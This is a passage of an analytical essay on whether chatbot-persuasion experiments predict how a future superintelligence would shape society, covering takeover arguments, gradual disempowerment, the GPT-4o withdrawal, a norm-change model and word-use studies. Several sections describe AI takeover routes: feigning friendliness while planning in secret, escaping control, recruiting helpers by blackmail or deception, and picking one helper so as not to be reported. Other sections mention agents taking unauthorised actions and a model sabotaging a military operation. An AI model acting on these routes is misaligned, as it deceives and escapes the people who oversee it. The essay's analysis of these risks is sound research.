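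This account is persuasive about the transition, when AI will work through existing offices and rules, but less convincing as a reason to dismiss a superintelligence with aims. Farrell and Shalizi argue that any AI descended from present technology will still lose information and will handle unusual situations worse than common ones. That may be true, but a system that loses information can still pursue goals. Farrell and Shalizi themselves say that macaques rely on a simplified picture of who would beat whom in a fight, and macaques act on their own behalf. The comparison with markets describes how today's models affect institutions but leaves open whether a later system would be an agent.

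### Whether an accidental origin matters

Effects with accidental origins are still real, such as people becoming less willing to apologise after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. But the origin matters for prediction, because a model's trait is likely to last only as long as its cause, or until someone removes it.

A model's tendency to favor particular words can disappear when a company changes its training data or the way it uses human ratings. A political lean from the same sources could also weaken or reverse. If a model now accidentally moves people 2 percentage points to the left, that is little reason to expect a system trained on different data decades later to do the same. It is a somewhat better reason to expect the later system to have some lean that its developers did not choose.

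Sycophancy seems to have a more durable cause. People tend to rate agreement highly, and developers train models on people's ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann found sycophancy in models from every company they tested. A future assistant trained to win its users' approval would probably be agreeable too, so we can predict a training artifact if we can predict its cause. But this prediction is about how the assistant would treat people, and it gives little idea of which policies or values would prevail.

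Calling these effects training artifacts also doesn't distinguish today's models from a superintelligence. If developers train a superintelligence, its dispositions will come from its data and the behaviour that training rewarded, and some of them may be unintended. MacAskill and Davidson say that the text used in early training may steer AI systems towards a few types of character, or make certain dispositions hard to overcome. They also think that some values might pass even to systems whose alignment had failed.

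A preference can have large effects even if nobody intended it. People's liking for sugar evolved without a purpose, but they have built plantations, trade routes and industries to satisfy it. A superintelligence might likewise pursue a preference that began as an accident of training, with great skill and over a long time. Its developers would have had no more reason to predict that preference than today's developers had to predict that language models would overuse "delve".

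The comparison with sugar applies only to things that a system pursues. ChatGPT overused "delve", but nothing suggests that it would have changed anything else to use the word more. Greater capability would not by itself turn an accidental habit like this into a stable preference, and the habit would have to become one before we could expect a superintelligence to steer society by it.

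## The objection that a superintelligence would use power rather than conversation

A superintelligence with a stable preference about how people should live would not have to persuade anyone to live that way. A government that owns the land can dam a river and flood a village whatever the villagers think. An AI that could invent technology, run companies and control money, machines and weapons could change people's lives just as directly. Experiments with chatbots mostly measure how far a conversation moves someone's answers to survey questions. If a superintelligence would use power instead of conversation, those experiments are a poor guide to its effects on society, whether the measured shifts are large or small.

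The objection can apply even to a very persuasive superintelligence. It might still choose means other than persuasion, because people can change their minds again, whereas physical changes such as a finished dam are more lasting.

### Routes to control

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that great intelligence would bring great power. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one chapter for an online reading group, he lists six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. Bostrom calls these superpowers, and an AI has one only if it is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. It could start with a few and acquire others, for example by using its skill at AI research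 to build social skills.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of that work, and its abilities grow extremely fast. It plans in secret while pretending to be friendly, and escapes human control if it needs to. Then it carries out the plan openly, perhaps starting by killing the people who could oppose it. Conversation is useful mainly during the secret phase, when the AI may need people to release it or help it, because by the end it no longer needs anyone's agreement.

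Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). A page on the book's website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, describes how software could act on the physical world. An AI with internet access could do whatever a remote worker or hacker can do. It could also take over robots, or get people's help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. The page suggests that a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough. If so, the AI would need to change very few people's minds.

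Some versions of the argument apply without superintelligence. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs of human ability could defeat humanity if their numbers and resources quickly came to rival those of human civilisation. It compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack us using only the internet.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts outlines the general argument for existential risk from AI in order to look for holes in it. Grace describes a rapid and a gradual route to AI control, neither of which has to involve public opinion. On the rapid route, AI destroys humanity through much better technology and strategy or after a burst of self-improvement. On the gradual route, AI systems accumulate power and resources because their greater intelligence lets them get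 these more easily than people can.

Grace doubts that intelligence turns into power so easily. An average person today can do far more than a Stone Age genius could, thanks to knowledge that other people have built up and shared. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. An AI could use society's knowledge too, but what it could do with that knowledge would depend on whether people let it own property, earn money or hold a position. If its owners kept everything it earned, it might do brilliant work for years without becoming any more powerful.

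The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related criticism in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the gap were more like the one between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants are much cleverer than mice but don't rule them.

These criticisms don't rule out a takeover. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating with each other, and a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats whether a misaligned AI would succeed as an open question. But if Grace is right that an AI's power depends on what people grant it, people's opinions of AI will matter as long as they can withhold that power.

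### Three versions of the objection

Conversation affects what happens in a society through two quantities, and chatbot experiments measure only one of them:

- effect through conversation = shift in opinion × weight of opinion

The weight of opinion is how much an outcome changes when people's opinions shift by a given amount. It is high in a close referendum and low in a secure dictatorship. The objection can then mean any of three things:

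- Power replaces persuasion. Opinion still has weight, but the AI has quicker or more reliable ways to get what it wants, so it doesn't bother to change people's minds.
- Human opinion stops mattering to outcomes. The weight falls to zero, and even an AI that persuaded everyone would change nothing important by doing so.
- Conversation survives as a minor channel. People still talk to AI systems and still have some say, but most of AI's influence comes from what it builds, buys and runs.

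Even if a superintelligence used power instead of persuasion, public opinion could still constrain it, because people who dislike what it is doing may try to stop it. It might then find persuading them easier than fighting them. Opinion could stop mattering only once AI had taken over most of the work of armies, offices and companies, which might be the case after the transition but not during it.

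Expert forecasts differ on whose opinions will still matter, and how much. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts these forecasts into three groups. In the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence and die out or become permanently powerless, so their opinions stop mattering. In the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence keeps control of it and can easily disarm every rival. Most people's opinions would then matter little, but the opinions of the few who controlled the system would matter enormously, and an assistant that influenced a dozen of them in conversation could affect the whole world. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning existing economic and political structures. The opinions of voters and customers would still matter, and today's experiments would apply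 most directly.

The minor-channel version of the objection is that conversation would account for only a small share of a superintelligence's influence. Suppose that share were a tenth for some outcome. If the AI turned out to be twice as persuasive as researchers had thought, its total influence on that outcome would rise by only a tenth. But this assumes that the effects of its different means add up. If a plan fails unless one engineer hands over a password, its success depends on the conversation with that engineer, even if machines carry out the rest.

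### Conversation as a route to power

People now control the data centres, laboratories, bank accounts and armies. An AI that wanted to control these things would have to get past those people. Talking is one way to do that, which is why Bostrom's list includes manipulating people.

Yudkowsky and Soares give some early examples on their website. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, partly to replace it with a model that flattered users less, large numbers of users demanded it back, which surprised several OpenAI researchers. They point out that GPT-4o had not been trying to win supporters. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. A survey of political attitudes would have found nothing unusual about those people, because they acted on false information and not because of their values.

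An AI looking for help might not need extraordinary powers of persuasion, whatever their upper limit turns out to be. Suppose it asks 1,000 people for a dangerous favour, and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of agreeing:

- chance that at least one agrees = 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

In an experiment that measured the share of people who agreed, the effect would be a shift of half a percentage point, which would look harmless and be hard to detect in a sample of a few thousand. The usual measures of persuasion can therefore greatly understate the danger when an AI needs only one helper.

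But asking many people is also risky for the AI. If it asks 1,000 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the request, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. A careful AI would have to find the right person instead of asking everyone, and experiments that assign strangers to a chatbot at random don't measure how well an AI could do that.

AI could also gain influence through ordinary work. Grace imagines a system that writes advertisements and does what the client asked, but slips in material that slightly furthers its own goals. Readers would see a message that neither they nor the client had requested.

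### Advice and delegated decisions

Much of what AI might do for a government or a company is advising its leaders or acting on their behalf, rather than talking with the public or using force. When a finance minister asks an assistant for three ways to cut the deficit, the minister decides among options the assistant chose. If the ministry then lets an AI agent manage its borrowing, the agent can make borrowing decisions without having to change anyone's mind.

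Experiments on conversation apply fairly well to advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people changed their decisions when an assistant mentioned things they had neglected, and a minister may respond in the same way, although ministers have staff and rivals who will check the advice. The experiments apply much less to delegated decisions. They may help predict whether people will trust an agent with a budget, but not how the agent will spend it.

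If alignment succeeds, conversation could become more important. Developers who had built a superintelligence that accepted limits might allow it only to advise, so it would affect the world mainly through words. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but that the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions would still delay decisions. In its example from the pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules required 15 days' notice. Under such constraints, busy officials could consider only a little of what a superintelligence could tell them, so what it chose to tell them would matter a great deal.

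Grace gives reasons to think AI could remain an adviser. On a large, one-off decision, a person with good AI tools may do nearly as well as an AI agent acting alone, because the minutes spent consulting the tools hardly matter. People also have reason to distrust agents whose values they can't verify. But competition favors letting AI make decisions alone, since a company that checks every decision may lose to one that doesn't.

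### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this competitive pressure, acting through the economy, the state and culture, could lead people to permanently lose control of society even if no AI seized power or set out to persuade anyone. They observe that large institutions serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think most of us underestimate how much this need for workers matters, because we have never seen a society without it.

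People are the economy's main producers and main customers. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP, and payments for labour are about 60 per cent. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff fall behind. Wages then shrink as a share of income, and households' share of spending power shrinks too. Businesses increasingly sell to whoever has money, which may mean businesses that AI runs.

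While this happened, people could grow richer for a time through investments or government payments and still lose influence over what the economy produced. In the more extreme case, AI operations would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities became hard to afford.

States need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that rely on oil revenue, which are often less accountable to their populations. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order or side with a crowd, but automated forces under a government's control might never do so. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted the laws, interpreted them and advised the politicians who voted on them.

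The argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that badly harmed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. That limit weakens once AI systems write, select and pass on ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

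Losses in one area worsen losses in the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and winning over the public, as tobacco companies did for decades. A state that supports people who have lost their jobs protects them from poverty but makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs their work. Persuasion therefore has a role in this account, but companies and politicians could do the persuading for ordinary reasons, even if no AI aimed to influence people.

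This argument about incentives rests on the strong assumption that AI will replace people in nearly every role instead of making them more productive. The comparison with oil states also has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that are already strong can evidently survive oil wealth, although Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

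If this objection is right, measurements of opinion could miss the change entirely. Chatbots might change nobody's mind, and the average citizen might hold the same views in 2040 as in 2025, even as those views lost influence each year.

### Evidence about how AI acts

The most relevant present evidence about a takeover by an AI that wants power is the behaviour of AI agents, which are systems that can carry out actions, such as running code or making payments, without a person approving every step. In 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions in real computer systems. These incidents are more relevant to such a takeover than changes in how often people use words like "delve", but they do not by themselves show that the agents prefer power. An agent may exceed its authority because it has misunderstood its instructions or because breaking a rule helps it finish the job. It might also seek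 access for its own sake, and only that would be a disposition towards power.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving an agent a routine task and leaving the password to another system within its reach. They would clearly forbid using the password in some runs and give vague instructions in others. They would also vary whether using it helped with the task. An agent that used the password only when the instructions were vague would probably have misunderstood them. An agent that broke a clear rule only when doing so helped with the task would be putting the task ahead of its instructions. If an agent used the password across many kinds of task, even when this was forbidden and didn't help, that would be evidence of something closer to a stable preference.

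Grace describes another possibility, in which an AI works hard to make a supermarket chain profitable but uses the methods a normal manager would. It makes plans and studies the competition but ignores most opportunities to gain control over anything else. If agents keep behaving like this as they become more capable, a takeover is less likely than the simplest version of the argument implies.

The gradual route requires different evidence, because people could lose control overall even if each AI agent followed its instructions perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. They also suggest measuring how complicated laws have become and AI's role in writing and applying them. These figures would show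 how much authority people had handed to AI systems, whatever the systems' character.

### A change in energy policy

Suppose a country that uses 300 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year holds a referendum on phasing out gas-fired power. AI could affect the result by talking to voters, or it could affect the power supply directly.

In the first case, voters ask their assistants about the cost of renewable energy and the risk of blackouts. If the assistants' influence on them is default influence, *DeliberationBench* is the relevant evidence. If a gas company paid for a chatbot that argued its side, *The Levers of Political Persuasion* would be more relevant. Neither experiment can settle the forecast, because the effect could fade or cancel out before polling day, and people who have changed their minds might not vote.

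In the second case, technology companies and manufacturers instruct AI agents to buy them cheap, reliable electricity. Before the referendum, the agents sign 20-year contracts for new gas plants with a combined capacity of 7 gigawatts. Running all year, those plants would produce about 61 TWh, a fifth of what the country uses. The agents have persuaded nobody, and opinion polls have not changed. The phase-out may still win the vote, but carrying it out would now mean breaking the contracts and replacing a fifth of the country's electricity.

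Findings about opinion do not help predict that purchase. It would be more useful to know whether buying agents keep to a spending limit, report their commitments accurately and ask for approval before signing something that will last for decades. Researchers could also simulate the purchase in a case where wind power, backed by storage, becomes cheaper than gas and equally reliable. An agent that was only following its instructions should switch to wind. If it kept choosing gas, the researchers would have found a disposition that surveys of voters could not detect.

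The government could still cancel the contracts if ministers were willing to pay compensation and voters were willing to accept higher bills. Public opinion would then matter a lot again, and an assistant that shifted it by even a few points could help decide whether the plants stayed open.

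## The case that later systems inherit the reach and trust of today's assistants

A company that runs a popular assistant and then builds a far more capable AI won't have to look for users, because it can put the new model behind the product people already use. Companies already do this with ordinary upgrades. In 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default model that week for everyone on ChatGPT's free plan and its low-cost Go plan, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*.

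Even if every leaning of today's chatbots is an accident, a later system could take over their users, their users' trust, their stored data and their places in institutions. Each of these might pass on reach, meaning how many people and decisions a system can affect, or direction, meaning which way it moves them.

### Users

OpenAI said at the end of July 2026 that it had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). As Asianet Newsable explains, the company's earlier claims of a billion included people who reached its models through other products, and only later did it confirm that ChatGPT alone had a billion users a week. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists OpenAI's weekly figures for ChatGPT in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026):

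| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | more than 900 million |
| End of August 2026 | more than 1 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | 1.2 billion |

Google reported a billion monthly users for its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta claimed more than a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Monthly counts include people who open an app only once a month, so they make a product look more widely used than weekly counts do.

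A later system that inherits today's user base would reach the same billion people whatever its values, so we can't predict from the user base alone which way it would influence them.

### Habits, stored data and places in institutions

People who hand a task to a chatbot for long enough may lose some of their ability to do it themselves. Ghosh and colleagues cite studies that link chatbot use to weaker critical thinking and to overconfidence in one's own ability. They also observe that people who catch a chatbot's mistakes in their own field may keep trusting it in fields they can't check. These habits would probably persist with a new model that did the job at least as well. The habits don't favor any particular opinion, but people who have stopped checking answers are easier for the next system to influence in any direction.

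Stored memory could make a new system influential from its first day. An assistant that has helped someone for three years may hold a record of their debts, health worries and family quarrels, and the company can give that record to a successor. The record also helps the successor keep these users, because a rival's assistant would have to learn everything again. It may even affect the direction of the successor's influence. An assistant that relies on what a person used to want will tend to favour those preferences, although they differ from one user to the next.

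OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users in February 2026, according to IT之家. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that business customers accounted for 40 per cent of OpenAI's revenue by July, and that the company expected half by the end of the year. Once a firm has connected an assistant to its files and trained its staff to use it, an upgrade gives the new model the same access. The new model also receives the firm's written instructions to the assistant, so some direction carries over, but it comes from the firm rather than the old model.

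A government may keep using AI but switch to a different model. MacAskill and Davidson imagine that a military has widely deployed a model of exemplary character. The model judges an operation unjust and sabotages it. The president then accuses its developer of building an ideological weapon, and the military gives the same access to a competitor's model that lacks this character and simply follows instructions. This is a thought experiment, but it describes a real weakness in any plan to pass good values down through a product, because a customer who dislikes the values can keep using AI and change suppliers.

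### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Trust is harder to transfer than a list of users. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a model many people found unusually warm, is a partial test of whether trust transfers. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from most accounts. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

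The users who protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o did not take to the new model easily, even though the app was the same, which suggests they were attached to GPT-4o rather than to ChatGPT as a product. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One person, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

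For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, and 28 per cent argued that no alternative was equivalent. One user writing in Japanese, quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), compared the old model to "a friend of my heart". Some people just thought the new model was worse. A Reddit user paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) praised GPT-4o's critiques of fiction and complained that GPT-5 had pretended to read a story.

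We can't tell from these samples how common such reactions were. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who were fond of GPT-4o but were happy to switch to GPT-5 had no reason to use a protest hashtag. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about 200 million between July 2025 and February 2026, although PYMNTS relays a report that growth slowed in the autumn after the backlash and stronger competition. These totals don't settle the question about attachment either, because new users may have replaced people who left. OpenAI could answer it by checking its records to see whether the heaviest users of GPT-4o were confiding in GPT-5 as often six months later.

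Lai found little discussion among the protesters of moving to another service, and in Wu's larger collection only 2.3 per cent of the posts with enough content to classify were mainly about alternatives. This is weak evidence of loyalty, because a campaign to bring a model back attracts people who want to stay. Still, it suggests that a product can keep its reach among people who distrust its current model.

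The episode also showed that users' attachment to a model can hinder its replacement. The protest kept GPT-4o available for another six months, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that emotional attachment to a model is a safety concern in itself if it leads users to oppose the model's retirement. A later system might avoid the problem by imitating its predecessor's manner closely enough for attached users to accept it. GPT-5 didn't do that, so its reception is a poor guide to how people would receive a successor that did.

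OpenAI can also change the model without asking the user. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. Some users noticed and objected, but OpenAI can still put a new model into use without first earning each user's trust in it.

### Public expectations and path dependence

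MacAskill and Davidson argue that AI character could be path-dependent, meaning that it could depend on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. They begin with a choice between an obedient assistant, which follows instructions except in rare cases, and an ethical one, which also acts on a broader understanding of what is good for the user and society.

The public has no firm view yet on whether assistants should have ethical commitments or be pure instruments, so the assistants people meet first will shape what they expect. People used to the first kind may be horrified when an assistant helps with something unethical, while people used to the second will find help with anything legal natural. Once companies and regulators had followed those expectations, either arrangement could sustain itself, even with the same competition and technology.

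MacAskill and Davidson see the same pattern in fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model. Society might come to criticise companies that let customers remove a model's ethical limits this way, or it might come to tolerate the practice.

If this is right, public expectations help set the direction in which later systems influence society, though only in broad terms, while an inherited user base does not. If the public expected obedience, that would limit how far an assistant could act on its own values, but it would not determine what people told the assistant to do.

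MacAskill and Davidson cite the large changes in attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition as evidence that opinion on new technologies can shift. These examples also count against their argument, because path dependence requires expectations that form easily and then harden, and the examples are better evidence that expectations form easily than that they harden. Farmers and governments used DDT widely for decades before many countries banned it, so early familiarity didn't protect it.

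The GPT-4o protest gives some support to the second. After 15 months with one default model, many users thought OpenAI owed them a choice of model, and 29 per cent of the posts in Wu's collection that gave reasons appealed to users' rights or fair treatment. OpenAI gave notice before the second removal but still went ahead with it.

The way companies build AI could also carry dispositions forward. MacAskill and Davidson mention that companies reuse training data, that one generation of AI helps build the next, and that employees may resist changing what they have always done. An assistant that writes training examples or grades a new model's answers could pass on its own standards. This would carry the direction of its influence forward without involving the public, but only if dispositions survive from one model version to the next.

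### A mathematical model of changing norms

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, offer a more precise account of how widespread use of assistants could preserve old values. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, usually simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, and describe values as positions on 60 scales. On any one scale:

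- *V* is the person's present position.
- *M* is the assistant's estimate of that position, learned from the person's past.
- *E* is the position that best suits current conditions, which keep changing.
- *N* is the average position of the person's social contacts.

At each step, the simulation changes *V* and *M* as follows:

- change in *V* = *w*(*E* − *V*) + *α*(*M* − *V*) + *c*(*N* − *V*) + a small random change
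- change in *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

Here *w* is how strongly people learn from experience, *α* is how strongly the assistant influences them, *c* is how strongly their contacts influence them, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate, *M*. When a person's values are changing, *M* is always somewhat out of date, so the assistant pulls the person back towards their earlier position.

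If conditions change at a steady pace, people end up a fixed number of steps behind them:

- lag in steps = (1/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*)

By default, *w* is 0.05, and *α* and *λ* are both 0.1. With these values, people without an assistant are 20 steps behind, and people with one are 40 behind. Raising *α* to 0.5 increases the lag with an assistant to 120 steps. If *α* stays at 0.1 but the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 steps. The harm therefore comes from strong influence combined with an outdated picture of the user.

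Tomašev and colleagues call it value lock-in when people stay attached to values that no longer suit their circumstances. In the simulations, recovery from a sudden change in conditions becomes much slower when *α* is above about 0.25 and *λ* is below about 0.1. The simulated people use their assistant less only when its estimate differs from their own values, so if both are out of date in the same way, they keep trusting it and don't notice the problem. Flattery can have a similar effect by hiding a real difference. The basic model also leaves out an obvious way to escape, because using the assistant less does not lower *α*.

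"Lock-in" overstates what the basic model produces, because Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effects of any single shock eventually fade. Under the default settings, the remaining gap in the long run halves about every 31 steps, compared with every 14 without an assistant. With *α* at 0.5, it halves about every 89 steps. One experiment ended 120 steps after the shock, too early to show most of the recovery, so a strongly influenced population seemed to be trapped. The model doesn't specify how long a step is, so the delay could represent months or decades.

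Two extensions produce more lasting effects. In the first, institutions adapt to what people value, so people who change slowly also slow the institutions around them. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from experience, conditions change half as fast as they would under outside forces alone. Adding assistants with the default settings reduces this from half to a third.

The second extension gives the assistant a fixed set of values, *C*, chosen by its developer. Suppose the assistant gives *C* and the user's values equal weight. With the other settings at their defaults and no influence from social contacts, the user ends up halfway between *E* and *C*, and stays there as long as *C* and conditions remain the same.

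In the basic model, an assistant's only direction comes from each user's own past. This extension adds *C*, a direction that the developer sets and can change. A company that replaced its model could let the successor inherit the users and everything stored about them, then choose a new *C* and move the same people in a different direction. Lasting lock-in therefore requires someone with the power and the will to keep *C* fixed.

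Religions and political systems can last for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could let a regime store and copy its values just as exactly, in supporters whose loyalty never wavers.

The DeepMind model helps identify which quantities matter, but it is not a forecast. Tomašev and colleagues chose the default values themselves, gave everyone an assistant with the same settings, and left out births and deaths, although generational change is one of the main ways societies change their values. They also treat *E* as the right place to be. They acknowledge that if conditions began to reward cruelty or the surrender of basic rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values would be protecting them.

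### Objections to the argument from inheritance

People can switch assistants. Google's Gemini has grown to a similar size to ChatGPT, and Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue thanks to business customers, according to PYMNTS, so it is risky to predict which company's future system will have the largest audience. But someone who leaves ChatGPT for Gemini still asks an assistant for advice, so competition changes which assistants people use without reducing the reach of assistants overall. Competition does, however, make it more likely that rival assistants' leanings will partly cancel out.

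Companies also replace their models quickly. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for longer than any other model since the first, and even it lasted only 15 months. This turnover makes it harder to pass on a particular disposition, but not reach, because each new model takes over the previous one's users. TVN24 reported that in late September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had strayed too often from its instructions, and released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol a day later, so users still got a new model.

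A scandal could destroy trust in AI assistants. ChatGPT has so far kept growing despite embarrassments such as an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. Those were minor compared with proof that an assistant had secretly manipulated an election. A few accidents set nuclear power back for decades in some countries, while others kept building plants. A forecast that assumes uninterrupted trust is therefore too confident, though people who depend on an assistant for work may keep using it after they stop trusting it.

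Governments could also intervene. A law that let people take their stored data to a rival would make switching easier, and a ban on using old conversations to build profiles would leave a new model with less information about its users. Rules about how assistants must behave could change the direction of an assistant's influence without reducing its audience. MacAskill and Davidson expect powerful governments to make demands once AI could threaten them. No American government, for instance, would want an AI that might try to overthrow it. If those demands came late and in a hurry, they might favour whichever company was closest to the government, so regulation could concentrate reach in that company.

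A superintelligence might not need to inherit users from today's assistants, because it could win a billion users itself with a better product or act through direct power without any users. Today's user base would make little difference to such a system in the long run. It would matter most earlier, when an AI could influence important decisions but could not yet acquire its own money, customers or access. ChatGPT took nearly four years to reach a billion weekly users. If the transition lasted only a few years, a system that started with those users would have a large advantage over one that had to find its own.

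The advantage also depends on who builds the system. A superintelligence developed in secret for a military would start with no public users, though its developers might give it access to weapons and intelligence files that no consumer assistant has.

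## What has been measured in speech and writing

An assistant with a billion users can change a culture by default only if its conversations have a lasting effect on those users. The best evidence of such an effect concerns vocabulary, because words are easy to count and researchers can compare today's speech and writing with material from before ChatGPT's release.

### ChatGPT's favourite words in podcasts

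Yakura and colleagues first worked out which words ChatGPT favours. They took scientific abstracts that people had written and asked three early OpenAI models to polish, improve or rephrase them. For each word they found *p*, the share of documents that contain it, in the original and the edited versions:

- preference = ln[*p*(edited) / (1 − *p*(edited))] − ln[*p*(original) / (1 − *p*(original))]

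A positive score means the models add the word more often than they remove it. "Delve" scored highest. When GPT-3.5 Turbo revised abstracts from one large archive, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold. Millions of people used this model for roughly 18 months, which made its word choices unusually easy to trace.

The researchers then collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026. They removed monologues and anything that sounded scripted, using a classifier they had trained on human ratings of hesitations, fillers and self-corrections. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of conversation. They also excluded words used in irrelevant senses, such as "Swift" in "Taylor Swift".

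The synthetic control for "delve" estimates how often people would have said it without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words, mainly "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars". These words are deliberately unrelated to "delve", because a near-synonym such as "explore" might become less common as "delve" became more common, which would exaggerate the effect. As a check, Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure for 100 words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and none departed from its control as sharply as "delve" did.

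The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its expected level, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcast category | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
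| Sample of all categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The rise is clear in science and technology and borderline in business. In the sample of all categories, the data are compatible with no rise. The headline figure of 44 per cent therefore describes people who talk about technology in public, not English speakers in general.

Other words became more common along with "delve". Yakura and colleagues tested 3,535 words in the science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly, while 8 became less common, 2 of them clearly. The rise did not appear when the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT. Words that ChatGPT tends not to use did not become rarer in speech, so people seem to have adopted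 some of ChatGPT's vocabulary without giving up their own.

### A second study of unscripted speech

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* covers far less speech, about 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. It compares 2019–2021 with 2023–2025, using the same number of episodes of each podcast from both periods. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 occurred in the recordings. Fourteen of these became more common and six became less common. The weighted average change across the 20 words was an increase of about 23 per cent, compared with a statistically insignificant increase of 3 per cent for their synonyms.

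The two studies found the same overall direction but different results for some words. In the larger study, "crucial" and "groundbreaking" rose relative to their controls. In the smaller one, "crucial" fell by a statistically significant 25 per cent, and "groundbreaking" fell by 41 per cent, which could be chance. The methods differ, since one study compares each word with a prediction and the other with its own earlier frequency. Even so, neither study alone is a reliable basis for predicting what will happen to a particular word.

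In the smaller study, "delve" rose by 47 per cent, but only from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, too few for the change to be statistically significant. Because the word is rare, even this large percentage increase is a very small change in how a person talks. Someone who speaks 15,000 words a day would have said "delve" about once every 23 days before and once every 16 days afterwards.

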